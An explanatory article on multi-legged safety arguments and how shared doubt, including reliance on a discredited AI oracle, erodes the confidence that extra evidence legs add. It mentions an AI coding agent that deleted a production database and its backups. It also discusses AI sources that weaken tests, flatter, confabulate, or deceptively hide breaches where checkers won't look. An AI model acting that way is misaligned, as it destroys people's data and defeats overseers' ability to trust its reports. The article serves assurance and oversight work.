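# Do multi-legged safety arguments keep independent support when an AI source is discredited?

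## What is a multi-legged safety argument, and what happens when one of its sources is discredited?

In a multi-legged safety argument, two or more lines of evidence, called legs, support the same claim about a system's safety. Engineers build such arguments for software in nuclear plants, military equipment and air traffic control, where no single method of checking provides enough evidence by itself. They hope the other legs will still support the claim if one fails. A new difficulty arises when an AI has produced part of the evidence and the people who relied on the AI stop trusting it. The AI's work may be part of one leg or several.

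### The parts of a safety case

Multi-legged arguments are used in safety cases. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra describe a safety case as a documented argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The claim is a statement about the system that may be true or false. The evidence includes test results, inspections and proofs. The warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, is the reasoning that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

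Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files, work inside its network. The agent may read support tickets and change code in one repository, but it may not touch the customer database. The company claims that the agent oversteps these permissions in fewer than one task in a thousand. Nobody should accept that claim without evidence. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported in April 2026 that an AI coding agent had deleted his firm's production database and its backups with a single call, as *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) recounts.

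Two legs support the company's claim. The first is a red team, people whose job is to provoke a breach, who spend three weeks tempting the agent with misleading tickets and carelessly stored passwords without causing one. The second is a test harness (software that runs the tests, records what happens and scores the result), which puts the agent through 4,603 ordinary tasks and logs no breach. The figure of 4,603 comes from *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004), a tentative first attempt at a formal theory of multi-legged arguments. If the agent overstepped once in a thousand tasks on average, a clean run of that length would happen only about 1% of the time, so a clean run supports the claim with 99% confidence.

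A leg is a set of evidence and assumptions that together support a claim at some level of confidence. Confidence is the probability that an assessor gives to the claim being true, and doubt is the remainder. The 99% also depends on the assumptions that the 4,603 tasks resemble the work the agent will really get and that one task does not influence the next. It also depends on the oracle, the part of a test that decides whether a behaviour counts as a failure, recognising a breach when one occurs. The red team's leg depends on the assumption that the team thought of the kinds of pressure the agent will meet.

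Bloomfield and Littlewood give two reasons for adding another leg. The first is that the existing leg may rest on weak assumptions. If the test tasks look nothing like the real work, running more of them will not help, and the company needs a different sort of evidence. The second is that the evidence may be weak because nobody can gather enough of it, even if the method is sound. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) writes for its inspectors, gives a figure of about 46,000 failure-free tests to show, at 99% confidence, that a system fails no more than once in ten thousand demands. A team that cannot run that many needs other evidence, perhaps from analysing the code.

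### Four kinds of two-legged argument

Practice came before theory in this field, and the practice was not uniform. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe four quite different constructions.

One multi-legged argument combines mathematical proof with statistical testing. The proof leg aims to show that the program has no faults of a certain class, provided that the formal specification captures what the engineers wanted. The testing leg aims for a weaker claim, about the program's probability of failure. Def Stan 00-55, a UK Ministry of Defence standard for safety-critical software, used this pairing. *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) lists multi-legged arguments among the key features of the full 1997 version, and describes it as the first standard to require a software safety case explicitly. The ministry later folded 00-55 into a broader standard, Def Stan 00-56, whose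 fourth issue also requires diverse evidence, according to *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* (Menon, Hawkins and colleagues).

Another kind of multi-legged argument pairs the quality of the development process with direct examination of the finished product. The standard example is Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. Its primary protection system ran on software, and the question was what probability of failure on demand (the chance that the system fails when the reactor needs it) anyone could claim for that software. In October 1991, a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate wanted excellence of production, independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to production from the operator (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation without an acceptable safety case.

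Sizewell B also had a secondary protection system that did not use computers. This is diversity of design, which protects the reactor when the software fails, whereas diversity of argument adds a second leg to guard against misjudging how often the software fails.

The nuclear procedure is still in use. ONR now calls its legs "production excellence" and "independent confidence building". It accepts that strength in one may reduce what is required of the other, though both must be sound. Stroud reproduces an EDF Energy slide with a further rule that a team cannot claim the same technique for both legs, which would be double counting.

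The remaining two constructions differ in how similar their legs are. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's objectives for air traffic software provide for a potentially complex leg alongside a deliberately simple one, which exists only to compensate for serious weaknesses in the complex one. In the other construction, both legs contain exactly the same evidence, but two teams analyse it without talking to each other. This arrangement relies most on the hope that different people make different mistakes. It offers no protection if the evidence is bad, since both teams start from it.

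The agent example does not fit neatly into any of these. Both of its legs are based on examining the finished agent, but with different methods and different people. That seems diverse enough, though it depends on what independence means.

### What independence means

In everyday safety work, and in ONR's usage, independent checkers are people who do not work for the supplier. Bloomfield and Littlewood need a stricter sense of independence, which concerns confidence rather than employment. In their example, each of two legs alone gives 90% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand demands, leaving 10% doubt. If the legs are independent, the doubts multiply to 1%, so together the legs give 99% confidence.

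They doubt that real legs behave like this, and their main reason also applies to the agent. Suppose the company discovers that its 4,603 tasks were not much like the agent's actual work. This is a fault in the testing leg, but it also suggests that the company does not understand the deployment very well. The red team probably planned its attacks using the same understanding, so trust in its leg should fall too, even though nobody has found a fault in it.

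Evidence from one leg can also contradict another. If a test turns up one failure of a kind that a proof had ruled out, confidence in the proof drops to zero. The testing leg may still support its claim despite that failure. By Bloomfield and Littlewood's figures, one failure alongside 6,635 failure-free demands still supports the one-in-a-thousand claim at 99% confidence.

Adding more clever people does not reliably solve the problem. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physical constants such as the speed of light, which found that physicists had overstated the accuracy of their measurements for more than a century, even though their worldwide community prides itself on checking and repeating results. Bloomfield and Littlewood call this "somewhat chastening" for anyone who hopes that diversity will do better with computers.

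The PocketOS deletion is a cruder example of dependence. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had violated. A post-mortem that Stroud quotes concludes that an agent's own confirmation cannot safeguard an irreversible action, because the same system chooses the action and generates the confirmation. The agent's behaviour and its account of that behaviour therefore form a single leg of a safety argument.

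In theory, dependence between legs can also give more confidence than independence would, if someone who knows where one leg is weak designs the other to be strong exactly there. This approach, called forced diversity, requires good knowledge of the first leg's weaknesses beforehand, and the second leg will have some new weaknesses of its own.

### Losing trust in a source

Every item of evidence has a source, such as a laboratory, a supplier or an AI system, and a source is discredited when people no longer trust its output. Suppose that in the agent example, the oracle for the automated tests was a separate AI system that read each log and decided whether the agent had overstepped. Months later, an engineer notices that the oracle approved every long log without considering the final pages. What has the company learned about the agent?

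Discrediting a source removes a reason to believe that the agent behaves well, which is different from providing a reason to believe that it behaves badly. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) borrows philosophers' terms for the two situations. Undercutting defeat means that the evidence no longer justifies the claim. The paper's example is an oracle that engineers validated thoroughly, but on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, the validation gives no information about how the oracle handles the changed ones, though it may handle them perfectly. Rebutting defeat means that some evidence contradicts the claim. If the engineer rereads the long logs and finds the agent querying the customer database, "no breach in 4,603 tasks" is false, and the tests that remain are too few to support the claim at 99%.

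Evidence that has only lost its warrant should be treated as if nobody had collected it, so confidence returns to the level the rest of the case supports. Contrary evidence can lower confidence further. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, use similarly cautious rules for evaluating a case. A confirmed objection normally makes its target "unsupported", and makes it "false" only when the objection is the target's exact negation. If a supporting claim proves false, the claim above it becomes unsupported rather than false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

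They also want evidence to come with its provenance, the record of who or what produced it, and with a description of the methods and tools used. This matters when a source is discredited and someone has to find everything it affected.

How much to throw out depends on why the source lost trust, and error is the mildest reason. If an oracle misjudges long logs, its rulings on short logs may still be good. Even so, when independent checks reveal a significant number of faults in nuclear software, ONR requires the operator to do more than correct them. The operator must re-examine the whole production process for similar errors, then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system meets its safety requirements. Applied to an AI oracle, this rule would put its other rulings under suspicion until someone had reviewed them. Some errors are also not limited to one kind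 of log. Stroud lists confabulation, the fluent invention of falsehoods, among the ways large language models fail, and an invented result could turn up in a short log as easily as in a long one.

A source cheats when it gets a good result in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as when an AI system told to make a set of tests pass weakens the tests. Once a source is known to cheat, any result it could have improved by faking becomes suspect, but results that somebody else scored against a fixed standard may still count as evidence. Sycophancy, also on Stroud's list, falls somewhere between error and cheating. A sycophantic source shifts its output towards what the reader seems to want, and people building a safety case usually want good news.

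Deception is worse than error because it can adapt to the checking. A deceptive source gives people a false picture of what it did or found, and it may do so only where they are unlikely to look. An assessor can identify this pattern in the output without deciding whether an AI system has intentions. Spot checks are then much less useful. If people check fifty rulings at random and all are correct, a source that merely makes errors is probably right about most of the rest. The same result tells an assessor much less about a source that could predict which rulings people would check. Deception can also show that a claim is false, as well as removing the warrant for it, because if an oracle concealed breaches, then breaches occurred.

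Suppose the company now strikes out every ruling that the AI oracle made. That removes all or nearly all of the automated-testing leg. The red team's leg appears untouched, and humans signed its report. But the same AI system may have written the red team's scripts or picked the scenarios it tried, and may have drawn up the list of harms that both legs set out to address. Before relying on the red team's leg alone, the company has to find out whether that leg was independent of the AI system to begin with, which the signatures can't establish.

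## How much confidence does a second leg add, and how does shared doubt remove it?

The company in the agent example wants two legs because either one might depend on a false assumption. The second leg adds the most confidence if its assumption would probably still be true when the first leg's is false, and none if the two assumptions are bound to fail together. Bloomfield and Littlewood used this idea to derive a formula for the least confidence that an assessor can take from one leg or from two.

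### The minimum from one leg

For the automated tests, let *a* be the doubt that remains when the tests have gone well and the leg's assumptions are true, and let *p* be the probability that those assumptions are false. For the clean run of 4,603 tasks, *a* is 0.01.

With probability 1 − *p* the assumptions hold and the doubt is *a*. With probability *p* they fail, and in that event Bloomfield and Littlewood treat the claim as certainly false. Weighting each doubt by its probability gives:

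doubt ≤ *a*(1 − *p*) + *p*

Suppose the company is 95% sure that its tasks resemble the real work. Then *p* is 0.05, the doubt could be as high as 0.0595, and confidence falls from 99% to about 94%. Running more tests reduces *a* but not *p*, so even an unlimited number of tests without a failure could not raise confidence above 95%.

Treating the claim as false whenever an assumption fails is more conservative than ignoring the evidence, because an agent may still behave well on tasks that nobody tested. The result is therefore a lower bound on confidence, not a best estimate.

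### The minimum from two legs

Now add the red team's leg. To keep the algebra short, suppose that both legs have the same *a* and the same *p*, and let *r* be the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. There are four possibilities:

| Whose assumptions hold | Probability | Doubt about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Both legs' | 1 − 2*p* + *r* | at most *a* |
| Only the testing leg's | *p* − *r* | *a* |
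| Only the red team's | *p* − *r* | *a* |
| Neither leg's | *r* | at most 1 |

If only one leg's assumptions hold, the argument shrinks to that leg and the doubt is *a*. If both hold, the formula still allows a doubt of *a*, which gives the company no extra credit for having two sound legs. The three rows in which at least one leg is sound have a total probability of 1 − *r*, so:

doubt ≤ *a*(1 − *r*) + *r*

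This formula is the same as the one for one leg, except that *r* replaces *p*. The second leg therefore adds (1 − *a*)(*p* − *r*) to the minimum confidence.

Bloomfield and Littlewood work through the case where *a* and *p* are both 0.1. One leg then gives 81% confidence. With two legs, confidence depends on *r*. Each value of *r* is easier to interpret alongside the ratio *r*/*p*, which is the chance that one leg's assumption is false if the other's is false.

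| *r* | Chance that one assumption is false if the other is | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% |
| 0.005 | 5% | 89.55% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 89.1% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 85.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 81% |

At *r* = 0.05, the company believes that if its test tasks prove unrealistic, there is an even chance that the red team also misjudged the agent's work. This halves the maximum confidence the second leg could add, from nine percentage points to four and a half. At *r* = 0.1, the assumptions either both hold or both fail, so the red team adds no confidence. The row for 0.01 represents independence, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The row for 0.005 represents forced diversity, which improves on independence by less than half a percentage point, so in this example nearly all the benefit comes from avoiding shared doubt.

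The paper derives the formula for a special case in which the two assumptions are "mutually exclusive", meaning that they are never both true, but these figures cannot satisfy that condition. If each assumption has a 10% chance of being false, at least one is false no more than 20% of the time, so both are true at least 80% of the time. Algebraically, the condition would require *r* = 2*p* − 1, which gives an impossible probability of −0.8 here. The formula still holds because the four-row derivation above does not need the condition. The paper arrives at 89.1% twice, once for "mutually exclusive" assumptions with *r* = 0.01 and once for independent ones, because these are the same case.

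The 90% ceiling comes from giving no extra credit when both legs are sound. Bloomfield and Littlewood also try the opposite extreme, in which two sound legs make the claim certain. With independent assumptions, confidence rises to 97.2%, though they call this perhaps unrealistically optimistic. Multiplying the two doubts of 19% would give 96.4%. Showing that the assumptions are independent is therefore not enough to justify multiplying the doubts, because the doubt that remains when the assumptions hold would have to be independent too.

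### Proof combined with testing

Legs of different kinds can do better. Take a proof leg and a testing leg, the pairing that Def Stan 00-55 used. If the specification is correct and the proof is sound, no doubt remains. The testing leg matters only if the specification is wrong. In that event the doubt is *a* if the tests were representative and 1 if they were not, which gives:

doubt ≤ *a*(*p* − *r*) + *r*

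Bloomfield and Littlewood get 98.1% confidence from the two legs combined when they set *a* and both values of *p* to 0.1 and assume independence. Testing alone gives 81% and proof alone gives 90%. The combination gives more confidence than testing would if its assumptions were certain, because each leg addresses some of the doubt that the other leaves.

That advantage also depends on *r*. If the tests have a 50% chance of being unrepresentative when the specification is wrong, the same formula gives 94.5%. If the two problems always occur together, it gives 90%, the same as the proof alone. A single misunderstanding of what the system is for can undermine both the proof and the tests, even though they seem to be very different kinds of evidence.

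### A network in which evidence changes the assumptions

For simplicity, these formulas all fix the assessor's doubt about each assumption at its level before the evidence came in. Real assessors may revise that doubt. After thousands of tests without a failure, for example, an assessor might reasonably ask whether the oracle can recognise a failure at all.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a model that allows for this. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show what depends directly on what. Each quantity has a table of probabilities, and learning the value of one changes the probabilities of the others. Their example is a safety system with a verification leg, which checks the program against its specification, and a testing leg. The claim is that the system fails less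 than once in a thousand demands. The network has five main nodes:

- The failure probability is the system's true chance of failing on a demand. Nobody can observe it directly.
- The specification is either correct or incorrect. The system is more likely to be unreliable if the specification is incorrect.
- The oracle is also either correct or incorrect, and its chance of being correct depends on the specification. This link carries the shared doubt.
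- The verification result depends on the failure probability and the specification. Against a correct specification, a flawless system usually passes and a flawed one usually fails. Against an incorrect specification, every system passes.
- The testing result depends on the failure probability and the oracle. With a correct oracle, a system that fails with probability *s* gets through *n* tests cleanly with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*. With an incorrect oracle, it always appears to get through cleanly.

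A sixth node records whether the assessor accepts the claim, which happens when both results are good.

The agent example fits this pattern if the company adds a check of the agent's permission settings. The company's written policy on what the agent may access is the specification, checking the settings against that policy is the verification leg, and the AI system that reads the logs is the oracle. Suppose the policy doesn't mention a backup copy of the customer database. The settings would pass the check, and an oracle working from the same policy would approve logs showing that the agent had read the backup.

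Two of the network's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. They are that an incorrect specification lets every system through and that a faulty oracle misses every failure, though neither is necessarily true in practice. The network also includes the optimistic assumption that the test inputs perfectly represent real use, so the only doubt in the testing leg is about its oracle.

### What happens when the specification is wrong

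Littlewood and Wright first suppose that verification never errs when the specification is correct. They give the specification an 80% chance of being correct and run 4,602 tests without a failure. If the specification is correct, passing verification shows the system is flawless, so the oracle makes no difference. All the remaining doubt comes from the 20% chance that the specification is wrong.

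How much doubt that leaves depends on what the assessor expects of the oracle in that event. The doubt about the claim is 0.00022 if the oracle would still be right and 0.098, more than four hundred times greater, if it would be wrong too. The test results and the chance that the specification is wrong are the same in both cases. If the oracle has an even chance of being wrong, the same formula gives about 0.055.

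Their formula for verification alone also gives 0.098, so the 4,602 clean tests add nothing when the oracle is certain to share the specification's error. This case in the network corresponds to *r* = *p* in the simpler formula.

Littlewood and Wright next let verification make mistakes. It fails one flawless system in ten and passes one flawed system in ten. The specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct. The table shows the doubt about the claim for different degrees of sharing. The middle row gives their published figures, and the other two rows come from their formula with the same settings.

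| Chance that the oracle is wrong if the specification is | Verification alone | Testing alone | Both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 0.12 | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 100% | 0.12 | 0.088 | 0.10 |

Adding verification to testing cuts the doubt by about half if the doubts about the two are independent. If there is an even chance of a shared error, it cuts the doubt by only about a sixth. If the doubts are completely shared, adding verification leaves the company less confident than the tests alone would have.

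The simpler formula could not produce that last result, since in it a second leg can never lower confidence. The network can, because a pass in verification has two effects. Verification weeds out flawed systems, so a pass raises confidence in the system. But a pass also raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 20% to 33%, because an incorrect specification lets every system through, while a correct one at these settings lets through only half. The tests can offset this second effect if the oracle is sound, but not if the oracle fails whenever the specification does.

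Littlewood and Wright found the same reversal at the high end of their plots and wondered whether such closely linked doubts are plausible. They may not be if two teams work separately, but they would be more plausible if a single AI system had drafted both the specification and the oracle from the same misreading of the requirements.

### The case that cuts doubt by almost two thirds

The network also produces a much more encouraging example, in which each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045. This shows that a second leg can be well worth adding. Littlewood and Wright call the example reasonably plausible and feature it in their abstract.

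The beliefs behind it are unusual, however. The assessor gives the following probabilities:

| | Oracle correct | Oracle incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Specification correct | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Specification incorrect | 0.25 | 0.10 |

According to these figures, the oracle has a 29% chance of being wrong if the specification is wrong and a 62% chance if the specification is right, so an error in one makes an error in the other less likely. The paper's text gives the covariance, a measure of how two things vary together, as 0.075, which would mean that the errors tend to coincide, but the table gives −0.075. The published doubt of 0.045 matches the table, so the sign in the text appears to be wrong.

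If the covariance were +0.075 and everything else stayed the same, the formula would put the doubt from both legs at about 0.09. That would be about a quarter lower than 0.12, instead of almost two thirds lower. The published result therefore illustrates successful forced diversity, and a company whose specification and oracle come from the same people, or the same AI system, should not expect the same result.

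### How good news can lower confidence

The most surprising result concerns a verification leg that supports the claim when it stands alone and damages it when it joins a testing leg. In this example the system passes 10,006 tests without a failure and also passes verification. The confidence that it meets the one-in-a-thousand claim is as follows:

| Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 |
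| Verification only | 0.9659 |
| Testing only | 0.999627 |
| Both | 0.9671 |

Verification alone raises the assessor's confidence from 80% to almost 97%. After testing alone, confidence is above 99.9%, but adding verification lowers it to about 97%. The second result is also favorable, yet it makes the assessor's doubt almost ninety times greater.

The assessor was almost sure at the start that the specification was correct, but thought that even a correct specification had less than a 1% chance of leading to a flawless system. A verification pass would therefore be very surprising if the specification were correct, but certain if it were incorrect. As a result, a pass from verification alone raises the assessor's doubt about the specification from 0.00034 to 0.0385, more than a hundredfold.

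That would do less harm if the tests could be trusted when the specification is wrong. In this example they mostly cannot, because when the specification is wrong, the oracle is also wrong about 96% of the time. This leaves the assessor with a nearly 4% chance that both are wrong, in which case neither leg provides any evidence about the system. Littlewood and Wright also note that the clean test run itself raises suspicion of the oracle, and therefore of the specification. In their figures this effect is small, raising doubt about the specification only from 0.00034 to 0.00042, and most of the harm comes from the verification pass.

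A single leg can backfire for a similar reason. In another of their examples, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 0.99583 to 0.66803. A long run without failures could mean that the system is very reliable or that the oracle misses failures. Here the chance that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. An oracle that has approved everything so far may be unable to detect a breach, so the company in the agent example should check whether its AI oracle ever reports one, for instance by giving it logs that contain known breaches.

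The order of the legs also matters. Littlewood and Wright searched for a case in which supportive testing would lower the confidence gained from supportive verification, and found none. They suspect that their model rules it out but have no general proof. In one case they found, 19,921 clean tests after verification raised confidence only from 0.67018 to 0.67025, though the same tests alone would have raised it from 0.59125 to 0.70759.

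If the claim is that the system never fails, clean tests can never reduce confidence in it, whether or not verification has come first. A system that never fails is certain to pass every test, so the probability that it is perfect and passes equals the probability that it is perfect. Dividing that by the probability of passing, which cannot exceed 1, gives the probability of perfection after the tests, which is at least as large as before. If the claim allows a small failure rate, as most practical claims do, this proof no longer applies and clean tests can reduce confidence.

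### How seriously to take the reversal

Littlewood and Wright warn that some of the values behind the fall from 0.999627 to 0.9671 may be unrealistic. They question the near-certainty that the specification is correct and the assumed spread of failure probabilities, which gives a lot of weight to systems that fail on almost every demand. They found such cases through a numerical search, and say their results show what might happen but don't predict what will happen when real experts judge real systems.

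The pessimistic rules also contribute to the effect. If an incorrect specification let through only some systems, a pass would be weaker evidence against the specification. Littlewood and Wright think the effect would survive some softening of the rules but do not establish how much. The milder reversal in the table of shared doubts is harder to dismiss, since it uses fairly ordinary values and needs only that the specification and oracle fail together. Two legs are still better than one in most of the cases that Littlewood and Wright plot, so neither example shows that extra evidence is generally harmful.

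They warn more confidently that entering one set of beliefs into a software tool can hide these reversals. They had not expected the reversals when they designed the network, and found them only by working out its formulas algebraically. The tool would have given a single number, with no sign that a good result had moved it in the wrong direction.

### Why a second leg is unlike a backup system

Littlewood and Wright began with an analogy between arguments and equipment. If a reactor has two shutdown systems and either can stop it, the pair is at least as reliable as the better of the two, even when their failures are closely related. A poor backup may add very little reliability, but it does not reduce it.

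Arguments lack this guarantee because a leg acts on an assessor's beliefs, including beliefs about the assumptions under the other leg. A shutdown system can act on the reactor whatever anyone believes about the other system. In the reversal above, verification leaves the tests unchanged but gives the assessor less reason to trust the oracle that scored them.

The analogy also fails when someone builds the argument. An engineer can test two shutdown systems separately and then connect them, though predicting how often both will fail still requires knowing how their failures are related. Littlewood and Wright could recover a model of each leg from their two-legged network, but they could not build the network from the separate models alone, because those models don't include how doubt about the specification relates to doubt about the oracle. Someone has to supply that link from knowledge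 of how people produced the two legs. If an AI system helped with both and nobody recorded it, the model will lack that link and the resulting confidence will be too high.

Recent methods for safety cases have the same problem. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends multiplying the doubts when two legs are diverse and independent. In its example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. The method also requires a separate claim that the legs are diverse enough. If the assessor is only 90% confident of that claim, the 99.5% is multiplied by 90%, and confidence drops to 89.5%.

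This is less than the 95% that testing gave alone, but for a different reason than in Littlewood and Wright's network. The calculation gives no credit if the diversity claim fails, even though the testing leg might still be sound. Counting the testing leg's 95% in that case would raise the total to about 99%. The low figure is more useful as a reason to examine the diversity claim than as a measure of what the company should believe. An assessor who does not know how the legs are related can instead calculate the highest and lowest confidence that any relationship would allow.

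For steps with more complicated connections, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, and they adapt Littlewood and Wright's network as an illustration. In their version, the oracle has a 95% chance of being correct if the specification is correct and a 2% chance if it is not. They find that the weak oracle partly explains why the test results carry so little weight. Nobody can directly observe whether an oracle is correct, so they add a node for how testable the specification is, which people can assess before testing starts. They caution that software cannot generate such a network from a safety case diagram, because the diagram does not contain the dependencies.

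*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*

(2026) distinguishes several sources that inform an opinion about the same claim from independent branches of reasoning that each suffice to establish it. Such diagrams can make the two look alike. Two legs that rely on one specification are an example of the first, so an assessor who treats them as independent branches will count the same reassurance twice.

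*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets a similar requirement when discussing the claim that an AI model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. Before two sources of evidence can raise confidence in that claim, someone should argue that they depend on sufficiently different mechanisms, which amounts to arguing that *r* is small. No formula gives the value of *r*. For two human teams, or a human team and an AI system, the best way to estimate it is from evidence on how often they make the same mistakes.

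## Do humans and AI systems make the same mistakes?

Nobody can directly observe *r*, the chance that both legs' assumptions are false, but researchers have counted how often separate programmers, or separate AI models, get the same question wrong, which is closely related. Programmers who work apart share many of their mistakes, and so do AI models from different companies. There is much less evidence on whether a person and an AI model share mistakes.

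### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

N-version programming protects a system against software faults. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, the versions run side by side, and a voter selects the majority output. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently, in which case two versions that each fail on one in a thousand inputs would both fail on only one in a million. Some engineers also wanted to use agreement as an oracle, counting any output that two versions shared as correct without checking it.

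Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten after an earlier project exposed ambiguities in it. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss their work with each other.

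Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set might have filtered out shared faults. All 27 programs then ran on a million more random cases. The oracle, which supplied the reference answers, was a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests in the earlier project.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. At least three programs failed on more than half of the 1,255 cases, and eight failed on two of them.

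Shared teaching does not explain why the programmers made the same mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the same mistakes as others. In one common fault, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. That works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases once the computer rounds the numbers. In another, programmers tested whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line.

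About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that compilers and tests may catch people's individual slips but leave behind the misconceptions that many people share. If so, the errors that survive careful review in two legs of a safety case may be more alike than the errors that reviewers removed.

The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other applications. The result also does not show that extra versions are useless. Knight and Leveson calculated how the programs would have performed in groups of three with a majority vote. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that these trios were on average about ten times more reliable than the single programs, though some trios were worse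 than some single programs.

### Why people who never talk still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why this should happen. They gave each input a number, which later writers call its difficulty. This is the probability of failure on that input for a program chosen at random from all those that programmers might write. If two programmers work separately, one program's failure on a given input does not change the chance that the other fails on it. Across all inputs, however, one program's failure makes the other's more likely, because it suggests that the input is hard.

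Suppose two people check the agent's logs for breaches without speaking to each other. Nine in ten logs are easy, and each checker misses 1% of the breaches in them. The rest are hard, perhaps because they are very long, and each checker misses half of the breaches in them.

| Logs containing a breach | Share | Each checker misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 25% |
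| All | 100% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

Each checker misses 5.9% of breaches. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.35% of breaches (5.9% × 5.9%). The true figure is seven times higher. When one checker misses a breach, the other also misses it about 43% of the time.

The general formula is:

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance measures how much difficulty changes from one input to another. It can't be negative, so separate authorship never does better than independence in this model. Eckhardt and Lee proved that separate authorship matches independence only if every input that occurs is equally difficult.

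The gap can be much larger when failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues work through an example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time and a randomly chosen pair fails together 0.37% of the time, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures. If the programs failed independently, the pair would fail together 0.0034% of the time, which is 110 times lower.

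Estimating the difficulty of real inputs would require many programs written for the same purpose, which almost no project has. The model therefore gives engineers a reason to expect dependence but not an estimate of how much. The reasoning also applies beyond programs. If some facts about a deployment are easy for anyone to overlook, the red team and the people who chose the test tasks will tend to overlook the same ones, even if they have never met.

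### How different methods could beat independence

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that everyone finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and let each development method have its own difficulties. The variance in the formula then gives way to a covariance:

chance that both fail = (average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

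If one method tends to do well where the other does badly, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independence.

Suppose the company replaces one of its human checkers with an AI model. The remaining person still misses half of the breaches in long logs. The model handles long logs well but misses half of the breaches in logs full of local abbreviations, which also make up one log in ten. No log is both long and full of abbreviations, and each checker misses 1% of the breaches in every other kind of log. Each checker misses 5.9% of breaches overall, the same as before, but the two now miss far fewer of the same breaches.

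| Logs that the two checkers find hard | Both miss a breach |
|---|---|
| The same logs | 2.5% |
| Logs that overlap only by chance | 0.35% |
| Entirely different logs | 0.11% |

The last row is the best case for pairing humans with AI. Littlewood showed in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that the same thing is possible in theory for hardware, so it isn't specific to software.

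A real pair of methods like this is hard to find. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in an experiment where researchers had planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues describe that case as rather contrived. They think nobody could currently justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

They are more confident of a weaker claim, that combining two equally reliable methods should beat using one of them twice, because two methods will always differ somewhat in what they find hard. Equal reliability matters because an AI checker that makes enough mistakes may be a worse second checker than another person, even if its mistakes are very unlike a person's.

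### How often AI models agree on a wrong answer

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, reports that people have begun to experiment with N-version programming again now that AI models can write programs cheaply. An obvious way to get diverse programs or checkers is to use models from different companies.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how diverse such models are. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Excluding questions that either model answered correctly matters, because two good models will agree on most questions just by being right.

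| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On HuggingFace every pair of models agreed more often than guessing would predict, and on Helm 97.5% of pairs did.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, an average pair from different companies gives the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. On HuggingFace, by contrast, extra accuracy adds about five points, while a shared company or a shared base architecture adds seven or eight.

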